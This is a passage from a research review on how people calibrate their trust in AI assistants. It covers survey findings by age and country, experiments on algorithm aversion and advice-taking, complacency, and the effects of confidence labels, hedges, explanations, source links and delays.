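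The strength of the relationship varied a lot. In the four studies that compared test scores with a single measure of receptivity, the scores accounted for about 0.5% to 10% of the variation in that measure.

Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a program can write a love poem may feel awe when it does, and that awe makes the program attractive. Someone who knows about training data and pattern matching is less impressed. In a study of 1,000 people, lower scorers found AI more magical and more awe-inspiring. They also thought it less capable and feared its effects on humanity more, so their interest in using it did not come from a higher opinion of its abilities.

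If the explanation is right, the pattern should also disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. In the last study, it reversed for those tasks. Lower scorers were keener than higher scorers to give AI tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, but less keen to give it other tasks.

Careless answering may account for part of this. People who click through a survey without reading will do badly on a knowledge test, and their ratings will tend towards the middle of the scale. Those ratings look enthusiastic on questions where most attentive people say no, and reluctant where most say yes. Among the undergraduates, 41.9% failed an attention check, although the result remained significant when they were excluded. The studies also measured people's existing knowledge rather than changing it, so they cannot show that learning about AI puts people off.

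The findings on self-assessment link AI literacy to overconfidence, while those on receptivity link it to reluctance to use AI. Both can hold because they concern different judgements. Tully and colleagues asked whether people want to use AI, while Fernandes and colleagues asked people already using it how well they had done. A programmer may not want a chatbot to write a wedding speech and still overestimate how many logic problems they solved with one. The studies also measured AI literacy differently, one with a test and the other with self-ratings. Neither measured whether people who do well on a test of AI knowledge are better at spotting a model's wrong answers, which matters most for calibration.

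Because people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it, Tully and colleagues suggest that businesses may benefit from marketing AI products to them and emphasizing how magical AI seems. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary of the research, warns that this kind of marketing may also lead consumers to overestimate what AI can do.

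### Liking for effortful thought

*Need for cognition* is psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys and seeks out hard thinking. It differs from intelligence and knowledge, and it could affect trust because checking an answer takes effort. In Shaw and Nave's experiments with reasoning problems, people with a lower need for cognition were more likely to adopt the AI assistant's wrong answers, as were people who trusted AI more. The problems suited people who like to think, because anyone willing to do a little arithmetic could find the error.

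Many people do not make that effort. When Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how they had used ChatGPT, 59% described relying on it heavily, for example by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. About 22% said they had worked out their own answer first, then used ChatGPT to check it.

Effort also varies with attitude. Koch describes a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 knowledge workers, who reported on 936 occasions of using generative AI. Those with more trust in the AI put less effort into critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities put in more. Trust may reduce effort, but low effort may also sustain trust, because people who rarely check an assistant's work rarely find mistakes in it and so have little reason to trust it less. A tight deadline could also push people to skip the checks and tell themselves that the tool is good enough.

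Self-confidence helped here, whereas in He, Kuiper and Gadiraju's study it led people to reject good advice. The difference may be whether the confidence was justified. Confidence can lead people to examine an answer, but those who overestimate their ability may dismiss it without examining it.

### Age, education and income

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. The youngest were the most likely to use chatbots and also the most likely to expect harm from AI over the next 20 years:

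| Age | Use chatbots | Expect AI to be bad for society | Expect AI to be bad for them personally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 37% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 30% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 28% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 28% |

Many older people said they were unsure, so they were not correspondingly hopeful. Pessimism about AI's effects is different from distrust of its answers, since a person can expect AI to take jobs and still believe its answers about tax rules.

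The University of Melbourne and KPMG asked about trust more directly in a global survey published in 2025. Younger people, people with higher incomes and people with a university education were more likely to trust AI, use it and have had training in it, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, upper-income Americans were also more likely to use chatbots (66%, compared with 41% of those with lower incomes).

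These groups overlap, and they differ in their jobs and the tools they have. A lawyer whose firm pays for a good AI assistant may trust AI more than a retired neighbour who has only seen search summaries, and age may have nothing to do with the difference. Ryser and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, describe the effects of age and education on trust as neutral or inconsistent across studies.

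The surveys also seem to contradict the finding that people who know less about AI are keener on it, but neither survey tested what people knew. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, AI literacy was associated with more trust and more use. Among Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI, 29% expected it to benefit them personally, compared with 17% of those who had heard a little. Regular users hear more about AI and feel more competent with it, so using AI may make people feel literate just as easily as being literate leads them to use it.

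### Country

The largest differences in stated trust are between countries. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI systems, for example by relying on their output or sharing information with them.

| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI systems | 39% | 57% |
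| Use AI regularly and on purpose | 58% | 80% |
| Believe they can use AI effectively | about half | about three-quarters |
| Have had some AI training or education | about a third | about half |

People in China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were consistently among the most positive about AI. Norway, Singapore and Switzerland were also fairly trusting for advanced economies, so wealth alone does not explain the differences. HRD's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use* reports that 50% of people in Australia used AI regularly, but only 36% were willing to trust it.

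Melbourne Business School says that the differences between the two groups of economies remain after adjusting for age and education. It suggests that people in emerging economies have more to gain from AI, which may encourage them to trust and use it. That is plausible but cannot be tested with this survey. The sample may also explain part of the gap. The researchers recruited through online panels, which overrepresent people comfortable with technology in countries where many people are offline. Adjusting for age and education would only partly correct this.

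Tully and colleagues found a similar pattern in separate data from 27 countries. In countries with more AI expertise, fewer people agreed, for example, that AI products make their lives easier. Each doubling of a country's expertise score was associated with about 6 percentage points less agreement. Adjusting for life expectancy, schooling and income reduced this to about 3.6 points, so general development accounts for a good part of the pattern. The expertise score is based on measures such as AI job titles, programming activity and coursework. A country can have many AI engineers and a public that knows very little about AI, so the comparison is weak evidence about individuals.

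None of these surveys shows which countries or groups trust AI too much or too little. The 57% and 39% figures are shares of people, not estimates of how often AI is right, so they can't be compared with an accuracy rate. Reliability may also differ between countries. If an assistant makes more mistakes in Hausa than in English, the same level of trust could be justified in London and excessive in northern Nigeria.

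People's behaviour does not match their stated trust here either. Ryser and colleagues cite the Melbourne and KPMG study's finding that 66% of employees rely on AI output without checking its accuracy, while only 46% of all respondents said they were willing to trust it. Some of that output will have been too trivial to be worth checking, such as a suggested subject line for an email.

Opinions can also change for reasons unrelated to the technology. Gottfried and colleagues report that between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans who lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61%. Among Democrats, that share rose by 20 points to 74%. The question was about the government, but answers about trust in "AI" may likewise reflect people's feelings about technology companies or their own prospects.

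To compare calibration between countries, researchers would have to measure over-reliance and under-reliance in each of them, on similar tasks in people's own language.

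## How repeated use and feedback change trust

Someone who asks an assistant ten questions a day for a year has thousands of chances to learn how reliable it is. This experience can bring their trust in line with its reliability only if they find out when it was wrong and then rely on it differently.

### Aversion and appreciation

Research on this question began with statistical models, before chat assistants existed. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies in which people bet on either a model's forecasts or a person's. In the first, 361 people used application data to predict MBA students' success. Some saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for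 ten more students.

The model's forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average, compared with about 27 for the participants'. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform them. In another task, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's, and seeing its results still made them less willing to rely on it. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person's errors clearly lowered confidence in that person in only one.

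Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because the researchers had described the model as sophisticated and an average error of 23 percentiles would disappoint anyone who expected precision. The mistake was to choose a worse forecaster instead. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that people often underestimate imperfect automation because they expect machines to be flawless.

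Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. The true weight was 164. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The researchers measured how far people moved towards it:

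weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, people gave advice a weight of 0.45 when it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move to 152 if the advice came from an algorithm and to 149 if it came from other people. The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

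The two papers are compatible. As Logg and colleagues point out, in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, participants who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. People started out fairly willing to trust an algorithm and became less willing once they saw it make mistakes. The task also matters. MIT Sloan (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies that found people preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than a human and the task did not seem to need personal treatment.

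### Learning from an adviser's record

Unlike a statistical model, which gives a number, a chat assistant can also argue for its answer. Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn how far to trust an adviser that does this. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

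In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, arguing for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many people switched to its answer on that question:

| Experiment | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
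|---|---|---|---|
| 1: conversation, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: conversation, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: conversation, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: conversation, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3: bare hint, feedback | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3: bare hint, no feedback | 19% | not tested | 16% |

People relied less on an adviser that had been wrong when they got feedback, which meant seeing the correct answer after each conversation. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The 10-point difference in favour of the worse adviser in Experiment 3 could easily be due to chance.

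The figures are lower in Experiment 3 because people were harder to persuade on the fifth question. In Experiments 1 and 2, it was one of the questions they were least sure of. In Experiment 3, it was one they had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, nearly half of those who had talked to the always-wrong adviser still gave up their correct answer.

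After feedback showed that an adviser had been wrong four times, 61% of people in Experiment 1 still followed it, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. When a question has two options and an adviser is always wrong, the answer it rejects must be correct, so these people had good reason to keep their own answers. But they were so unsure of those answers that the researchers estimate about 40% would have switched by chance, so the adviser's arguments account for only part of the 61%.

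Experiment 3 also tested whether people learn more about an adviser from a conversation than from its answers alone. Some participants saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. Hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did. A good record raised reliance on both, with no clear difference in the size of the increase. People may simply have learned whether the adviser's answers were usually right, as they would with any other clue.

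### Spotting errors without blaming the adviser

People without feedback noticed some of the false answers. In the first conversation of Experiments 1 and 2, before the adviser had a track record, its true answers persuaded 84% of the people who disagreed with it, and its false answers persuaded 57%. On the final question, true answers were no longer more persuasive. In Experiment 1, they persuaded 76% of people and false ones 82%, a difference that could be due to chance.

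The likely reason is that people felt sure of their answers to the early questions and unsure of the last one. Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the model's truth advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. The advantage also depended on discussion, since bare hints did not produce it.

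Resisting false answers did not teach people to distrust the adviser. In the conversations without feedback in Experiment 3, people who disagreed with the adviser on the first four questions accepted its answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. By the fifth question, the always-wrong adviser had lost none of its influence. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

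That caution had some basis, because participants were wrong on 45% of the questions they had answered with at least 90% confidence. When the adviser disagreed with them, that was only weak evidence that the adviser was wrong, and they could find out who was right only by checking an outside source.

People also did not learn from the feedback why the adviser was wrong. In Experiment 1, those with the always-wrong adviser thought it was about as likely to be mistaken as to have been told to mislead them. The difference matters outside the laboratory because deliberate errors may occur exactly where they do the most harm, rather than being scattered as accidental ones might be.

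### Human advisers and a high starting point

In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. The 263 people taking advice did not know which adviser they had, though 94% of those talking to GPT-5 guessed correctly. Across the five questions, people ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time.

A good record also increased trust in the model more than trust in human advisers. On the last question, 90% of people followed the model if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to show a real difference. Human advisers often knew little about the subject and made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they were defending the right answer, compared with 4.8% for the model. One claimed that "Mount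 Everest isn't even a mile tall". Such explanations may have made advisers look ignorant even when feedback confirmed their answers. People may also expect machines to behave more consistently than humans, and so give more weight to a machine's record.

Jones and colleagues found that 83% of people who disagreed with GPT-5 in the first conversation took its answer. After four correct answers, the figure was 90%, which was not significantly higher. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to defer to the model only after it had proved reliable. They conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it, rather than gaining trust over time.

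That slightly understates how much a good record can raise reliance, because the adviser was right more often in those first conversations than on the last question, which inflated the starting figure. In a comparison that balanced true and false answers, reliance started at 74%, rose to 90% after a perfect record and fell to 55% after a mixed one. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, and another way of adjusting for truth left the rise uncertain, but the high starting point and the fall after errors are clear.

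These results come from narrow conditions. The first three experiments used students at one American university and an older model. Experiment 4 used a newer model and adults recruited online, but everyone in it received feedback, so only students were tested without feedback. All five conversations happened in one session, and nobody earned more for correct answers. The advisers also had to defend assigned positions, which may make their errors more or less convincing than those of an ordinary assistant.

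### How much each outcome should change trust

Trust that starts high has more room to fall than to rise. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard formula for how beliefs should change. It treats a person's opening estimate *p* as if it came from *S* earlier answers:

new estimate = (*S* × *p* + successes) / (*S* + successes + failures)

Suppose a user thinks an assistant is right 80% of the time, and is as sure of this as if they had checked ten answers and found eight correct. One more correct answer should raise the estimate to 9/11, or about 82%, while one wrong answer should lower it to 8/11, or about 73%. The wrong answer changes the estimate four times as much as the correct one. It can therefore be sensible to lose trust faster than one gains it, and doing so does not by itself show a bias against machines.

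People often don't change their stated estimate of an AI's reliability after learning whether it was right. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, they gave exactly the same estimate as before.

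On average, people's estimates moved about half as far as the formula required, but the estimates that changed moved almost the full distance. The second figure is higher partly because it excludes cases where the estimate stayed the same. Some people may also have changed their minds slightly without changing their estimate, because few would bother to move a slider from 80 to 82. People were more likely to change their estimates when an outcome contradicted their expectations more strongly, so a run of ordinary successes may have little effect on the estimates they report.

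People may know how accurate an adviser is and still fail to apply that knowledge to individual decisions. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes two experiments in which 89 people worked with seven artificial advisers of differing accuracy and confidence. Advice improved people's decisions, but less than it could have, and the shortfall was particularly large with the best advisers. It persisted when participants knew exactly how good they and the adviser were. They seemed to accept that the adviser was better on average, but to go against its advice too often in individual cases.

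This is undertrust, whereas many of Jones and colleagues' participants trusted too much. The form of the advice may explain some of the difference, because Jones and colleagues' one-line hints persuaded far fewer people than their conversations did. People may give too little weight to a plain recommendation and too much to one backed by arguments.

### Which everyday tasks give feedback

In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people found out promptly and definitely whether each answer was right. People rarely get such feedback when they use an assistant. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula or a short program can run it and may see at once that it fails, but advice about diet or investments may take years to prove good or bad. An applicant who doesn't get a job rarely knows whether the assistant's career advice was at fault, since the employer may have had a stronger candidate. An invented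 detail about a medieval king may never cause the reader any trouble, so the error may go unnoticed.

Code can pass its checks and still be wrong, so it gives users less feedback than it seems to. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that could write and change code by itself. The agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code that passed them despite a hidden defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defects, and others found evidence of them but misread it.

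People who see only some of an AI system's errors can be worse informed than they realize. Suppose an assistant writes 100 programs and ten are faulty, but only three of those fail visibly. A user who counts the failures will conclude that the assistant is right 97% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. More use will not correct the estimate, because the other seven faults stay hidden. Tests designed to find those faults would correct it.

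### After meeting a hallucination

Outside experiments, people who discover a false answer don't usually give up on the assistant. In a winter 2024–25 survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% of ChatGPT users said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant loss. This reaction is milder than the early research on algorithms might suggest. But about a third of the users had never noticed a hallucination or were unsure whether they had, so some of those who reported no change may not have noticed one.

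Some respondents lost trust during the survey itself, which included an example of a hallucination. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure." This person had presumably received false answers during months of use without recognizing them, and lost trust only after seeing the example.

About half of users said they checked some answers and not others, 38% said they always checked, and 11% never did. A quarter decided whether to check based on how serious a mistake might be, checking facts for a university essay, for example, but not for casual curiosity. One said they trusted the information fully if it was "ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% if it had to be correct.

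Checking an assistant's answers more carefully when a question matters more is a good habit, because it directs effort to the most harmful errors. This is true even though the importance of a question does not make the assistant less accurate.

Other habits were less useful. One user checked only answers that seemed wrong or unclear, which would let through most hallucinations that read well. Some said that they checked everything but also that they accepted the assistant's summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues see the survey as evidence that users calibrate their trust. It does show that people vary their trust with context, but it cannot show whether their trust ended up closer to the right level, because it did not record how accurate the answers were or what users did with them.

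### When errors become rare

As an assistant improves, its users encounter fewer errors. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, about 77% of users would get five independent answers with no mistakes. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study could learn quickly because the poor advisers were wrong either half the time or every time.

Researchers on automation use the term *complacency* when people monitor a system less often than they should and so miss its failures. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, and both novices and experts show it. In one study the paper describes, people detected more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

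Aviation is an extreme case. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that people working with systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure and trust the system too much. Ten million hours is more than a hundred working lives, so operators can learn almost nothing about such a failure from their own experience.

In medicine, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that users of decision support are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are multitasking, and their shift is nearly over. A usually accurate model may also give a confident answer on a kind of case that its training data did not cover. A busy clinician who has seen it get hundreds of ordinary cases right has little reason to question that answer.

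Users of AI agents describe the same change in themselves. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described checking the system's work at first, then deciding to leave it to do the job: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said that a citation to a non-existent article had "snapped me out of it" and led them to check more. The interviews could not show how long the extra checking lasts. The programming experiment compared visible and hidden errors, not agents with different error rates. The evidence that people watch more reliable systems less closely therefore still comes mainly from older kinds of automation.

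Checking a better system less often can be the right decision, because each check is less likely to find an error. Whether users end up better off depends on how fast their attention falls compared with the error rate. Suppose an assistant improves from the first row of this table to either the second or the third:

| Answers that are wrong | Errors the user catches | Errors missed per 1,000 answers |
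|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 50 |
| 8% | 20% | 64 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 |

A small improvement in reliability leaves the user worse off if they stop checking for errors because of it. A large improvement reduces the number of missed errors even though the user catches hardly any. But people may also give a more reliable assistant more important work. If each missed error in the last row does ten times as much damage as one in the first, the nine errors do more damage in total than the original 50.

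## Showing users when to check an answer

As an assistant improves, people check fewer of its answers, so it matters more which ones they check. Designers have tried to guide that choice by adding aids to each answer, such as a confidence label, a link or a short delay. An aid is useful if it makes people doubt wrong answers more than right ones. If it makes them doubt all answers equally, it reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

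### Confidence labels

The most direct aid is a label beside each answer that shows how likely the answer is to be right. If a "low confidence" label appears mostly on wrong answers, users can check only the answers with that label.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested the effect of accurate and misleading confidence labels. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw an adviser's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The adviser was a script that gave the right answer to half the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study got about 26% right.

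The confidence label matched the answer on eight puzzles, meaning it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. It was misleading on seven and medium on the other five. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label matched (95% interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points when it was misleading (0 to 4).

Misleading confidence labels did harm mainly by making people reject good advice. For participants who first answered wrongly and then received the right answer, Fregosi and colleagues calculated an odds ratio that is above 1 if more of them kept their mistake than corrected it. The ratio was 0.54 with matching labels and 6.29 with misleading ones. For participants who first answered correctly and then received wrong advice, the equivalent ratio rose only from 0.14 to 0.46, so more of them kept their right answer than gave it up, even when the wrong advice came with high confidence.

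Nobody received advice without labels, so the 20 points do not measure the benefit of having labels. Each puzzle also had the same label for everyone, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap between 20 and 2.

Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label was accurate for only eight, which is close to chance, but it still influenced people. They also rated advice with a high label as more useful than advice with a low one (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the label was accurate made much less difference to these ratings (2.21 against 2.09). A company that judges its labels by user satisfaction would therefore have a reason to make them too confident.

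Accurate labels are hard to produce for a chat assistant's answers. Models' stated confidence tends to be too high, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out that reliable estimates of uncertainty are harder to compute for language models than for earlier predictive systems. Long answers are also harder to label, since one label may have to cover nine true claims and a false one. But the label doesn't have to come from the model that wrote the answer. In the trial with 72 physicians described earlier, the traffic-light ratings drew on three other models, and the physicians who saw them did better.

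### Hedged wording

A model can also express doubt in words, for example by starting an answer with "I'm not sure, but". Steyvers and colleagues found that such phrases lower readers' confidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report that only some ways of expressing uncertainty help people rely on a model appropriately.

Three of the same researchers had tested hedges in September 2023, with 404 Americans who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from an AI search assistant that was right half the time. People got about 64% of the questions right when the assistant never hedged, and 73% when some of its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". An impersonal version ("It's unclear, but") had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

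People without an assistant did at least as well, with 74% right. They reported searching the web for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people whose assistant never hedged. First-person hedges may have helped partly by prompting people to search for themselves, which they reported doing more often when an answer was hedged. The hedges also made people less willing to use the assistant in future.

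### Explanations

In their 2025 experiment, Kim and colleagues tested explanations and source links together. They asked 308 Americans eight hard questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. With each question, participants saw an answer from an invented assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. The table shows how often they gave Theta's answer as their own:

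| What came with the answer | Right answers adopted | Wrong answers adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People adopted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. As a result, the wrong answer often looked more plausible than the right one.

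In a study by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to adopt right answers, but also somewhat more likely to adopt wrong ones. An explanation should expose a bad answer by showing that the reasons for it are bad, but Kim and colleagues suggest that the qualities that make explanations easy to follow may also lead to over-reliance.

Explanations help when checking them is easier than solving the problem. Suppose an assistant draws a route through a maze. Finding a route may take several minutes, but anyone can see within seconds whether the line crosses a wall. Checking an explanation of why a medieval treaty failed, however, may take longer than looking up the answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice when checking was more worthwhile.

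Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' materials happened to be easy to check because they contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes" but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Readers could see the problem without knowing any geography, because 213 is about half of 430. People adopted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

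Kim and colleagues propose that software could find contradictions and highlight them. This might help, since seven in ten people accepted an answer that its explanation had undermined. But this evidence comes from only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Contradictions may also become a rarer clue, because the model in Wen and colleagues' study argued more consistently for its wrong answers after RLHF.

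### Links to sources

Unlike explanations, links made people both more likely to adopt right answers and less likely to adopt wrong ones. When answers came without an explanation, the increase was about 6 percentage points and the decrease was 10.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. People who open links may also be more careful in general, so the links may not account for the whole difference. People who opened a link still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the linked pages were mostly accurate.

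Some participants treated the mere presence of links as evidence that an answer was correct. Among people who saw a wrong answer without an explanation, average confidence in their final answer was 5.43 out of 7 with links and 4.92 without. The links in this experiment led to real and relevant pages. Invented or irrelevant links could reassure people in the same way without helping them find the error.

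People can also miss a conflict between an answer and its source. In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues showed 21 people AI recommendations for everyday decisions. Each person saw one recommendation that misreported its source and one that broke a requirement stated in the task. Six people identified the broken requirement, but only one identified the misreported source. People could find the broken requirement by comparing the recommendation with a short list, but to find the misreported source they had to read the source and remember what the assistant had written about it.

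### General warnings

Many assistants show a line such as "AI can make mistakes" next to every answer. Because the line is the same for right and wrong answers, it can't help people tell them apart. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that people may stop noticing a disclaimer they see repeatedly, or may take it as a sign of openness and trust the system more. The warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment also did not reduce trust in false health information.

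The warning also repeats what most people already know. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. When respondents marked which parts of sample messages they found helpful, they favoured instructions to check the results over reminders that AI can be wrong. Some asked how to check, or how often the AI was wrong.

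The survey measured which messages people liked, not whether any of them led to more checking. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI products and may prefer messages that put less emphasis on mistakes. Still, an instruction to verify at least gives readers something to do, and it would be more useful if it named the claim to verify and where to check it.

### Slowing people down

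Another approach is to use *cognitive forcing functions*, which make it harder to accept an answer immediately. An interface may ask people to commit to their own answer before it shows the AI's, or make them wait several seconds before they can accept it. Someone who has already written down an answer will notice when the AI disagrees and may look into why, though this helps less if the answer was only a guess.

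*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) cites research in which such devices reduced over-reliance. But all participants in both its own experiment and Fregosi and colleagues' answered first, so neither experiment shows how much answering first contributes.

An extra step can also make people less careful. Many assistants now ask clarifying questions before they answer, such as whether the user wants to install a smart lock themselves or have someone do it. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of these questions on 180 people, half of whom answered two questions before each recommendation. Each participant judged three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, such as installation within a week.

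| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the questions let the assistant match people's preferences. But people who answered questions also accepted more of the faulty recommendations. They did so 60% of the time when the fault was in a part that the questions had covered, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. That part followed the preference they had just stated, which may have distracted them from the requirement it broke. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering the questions can make people feel that the assistant understands their needs, so they see less reason to check its recommendations.

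### Matching the aid to the user's trust

People who trust an assistant too much and people who trust it too little need different aids. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants could check a chatbot's answers. Those who trusted the chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

Srinivasan and Thomason tried adapting the aid to each user. With an AI's help, laypeople answered 30 science questions and doctors made 30 diagnoses. After each problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. These ratings predicted whether they would accept its next piece of advice. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

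If a participant's trust fell below 5, the system added an explanation in favour of its next answer. If trust rose above 8, it added a counter-explanation, which gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, but one used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each group. The results below are for moments of low or high trust:

| | No aid | Adaptive aid |
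|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers adopted when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct answers rejected when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Final answers correct, both cases together | 58.4% | 67.8% |

In the experiments with a simulated AI, showing explanations only at these moments worked better than showing the same ones on every problem, and constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. Making people wait 10 seconds before their final decision also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A 10-second message that "the AI is thinking" did not help when trust was low, and it would have been a dubious method anyway because the AI did no extra thinking.

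An ordinary assistant cannot directly measure how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of the interaction, and the best estimates correlated with people's own ratings at only about 0.51. Ordinary users also seldom learn straight away whether an answer was right.

The comparison also has a statistical weakness. Receiving an aid early can change people's later trust, so the high-trust moments in one group may involve different kinds of people and problems from those in the other.

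High trust is not always a mistake. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that it may need less correction when the AI is much more accurate than the user. Supporting explanations also carry a risk. The system gives them for wrong answers as well as right ones, so they can persuade a user whose doubts are justified.

### What the aids cost

An aid that catches errors can still lower overall accuracy if it also makes people reject good answers. Kim and colleagues' results can be used to estimate when this happens, assuming that the rates at which people adopt right and wrong answers don't change with the assistant's accuracy. Links alone would then lead to the highest number of correct final answers only if the assistant is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, links with an explanation do better, even though people adopt more wrong answers with them. If the assistant is right 90%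 of the time, people would get about 74% of the questions right with links and an explanation, 69% with links alone, and 90% by adopting every answer. In practice, people would probably learn to follow such an assistant more often.

Delays also become harder to justify as assistants improve. Suppose a 10-second wait reduces the share of wrong answers that people adopt from 80% to 70% and has no effect on right ones. Over 1,000 answers, users would wait about 2 hours 47 minutes in total. If 50 of the answers are wrong, the waits prevent five errors, or one for about every 33 minutes of waiting. If only ten are wrong, the full 2 hours 47 minutes prevents one error. That much waiting may be worthwhile to prevent an error in a drug dose, but not in a film recommendation. Delaying only doubtful or important answers would take much less time, but the system would first have to identify them.

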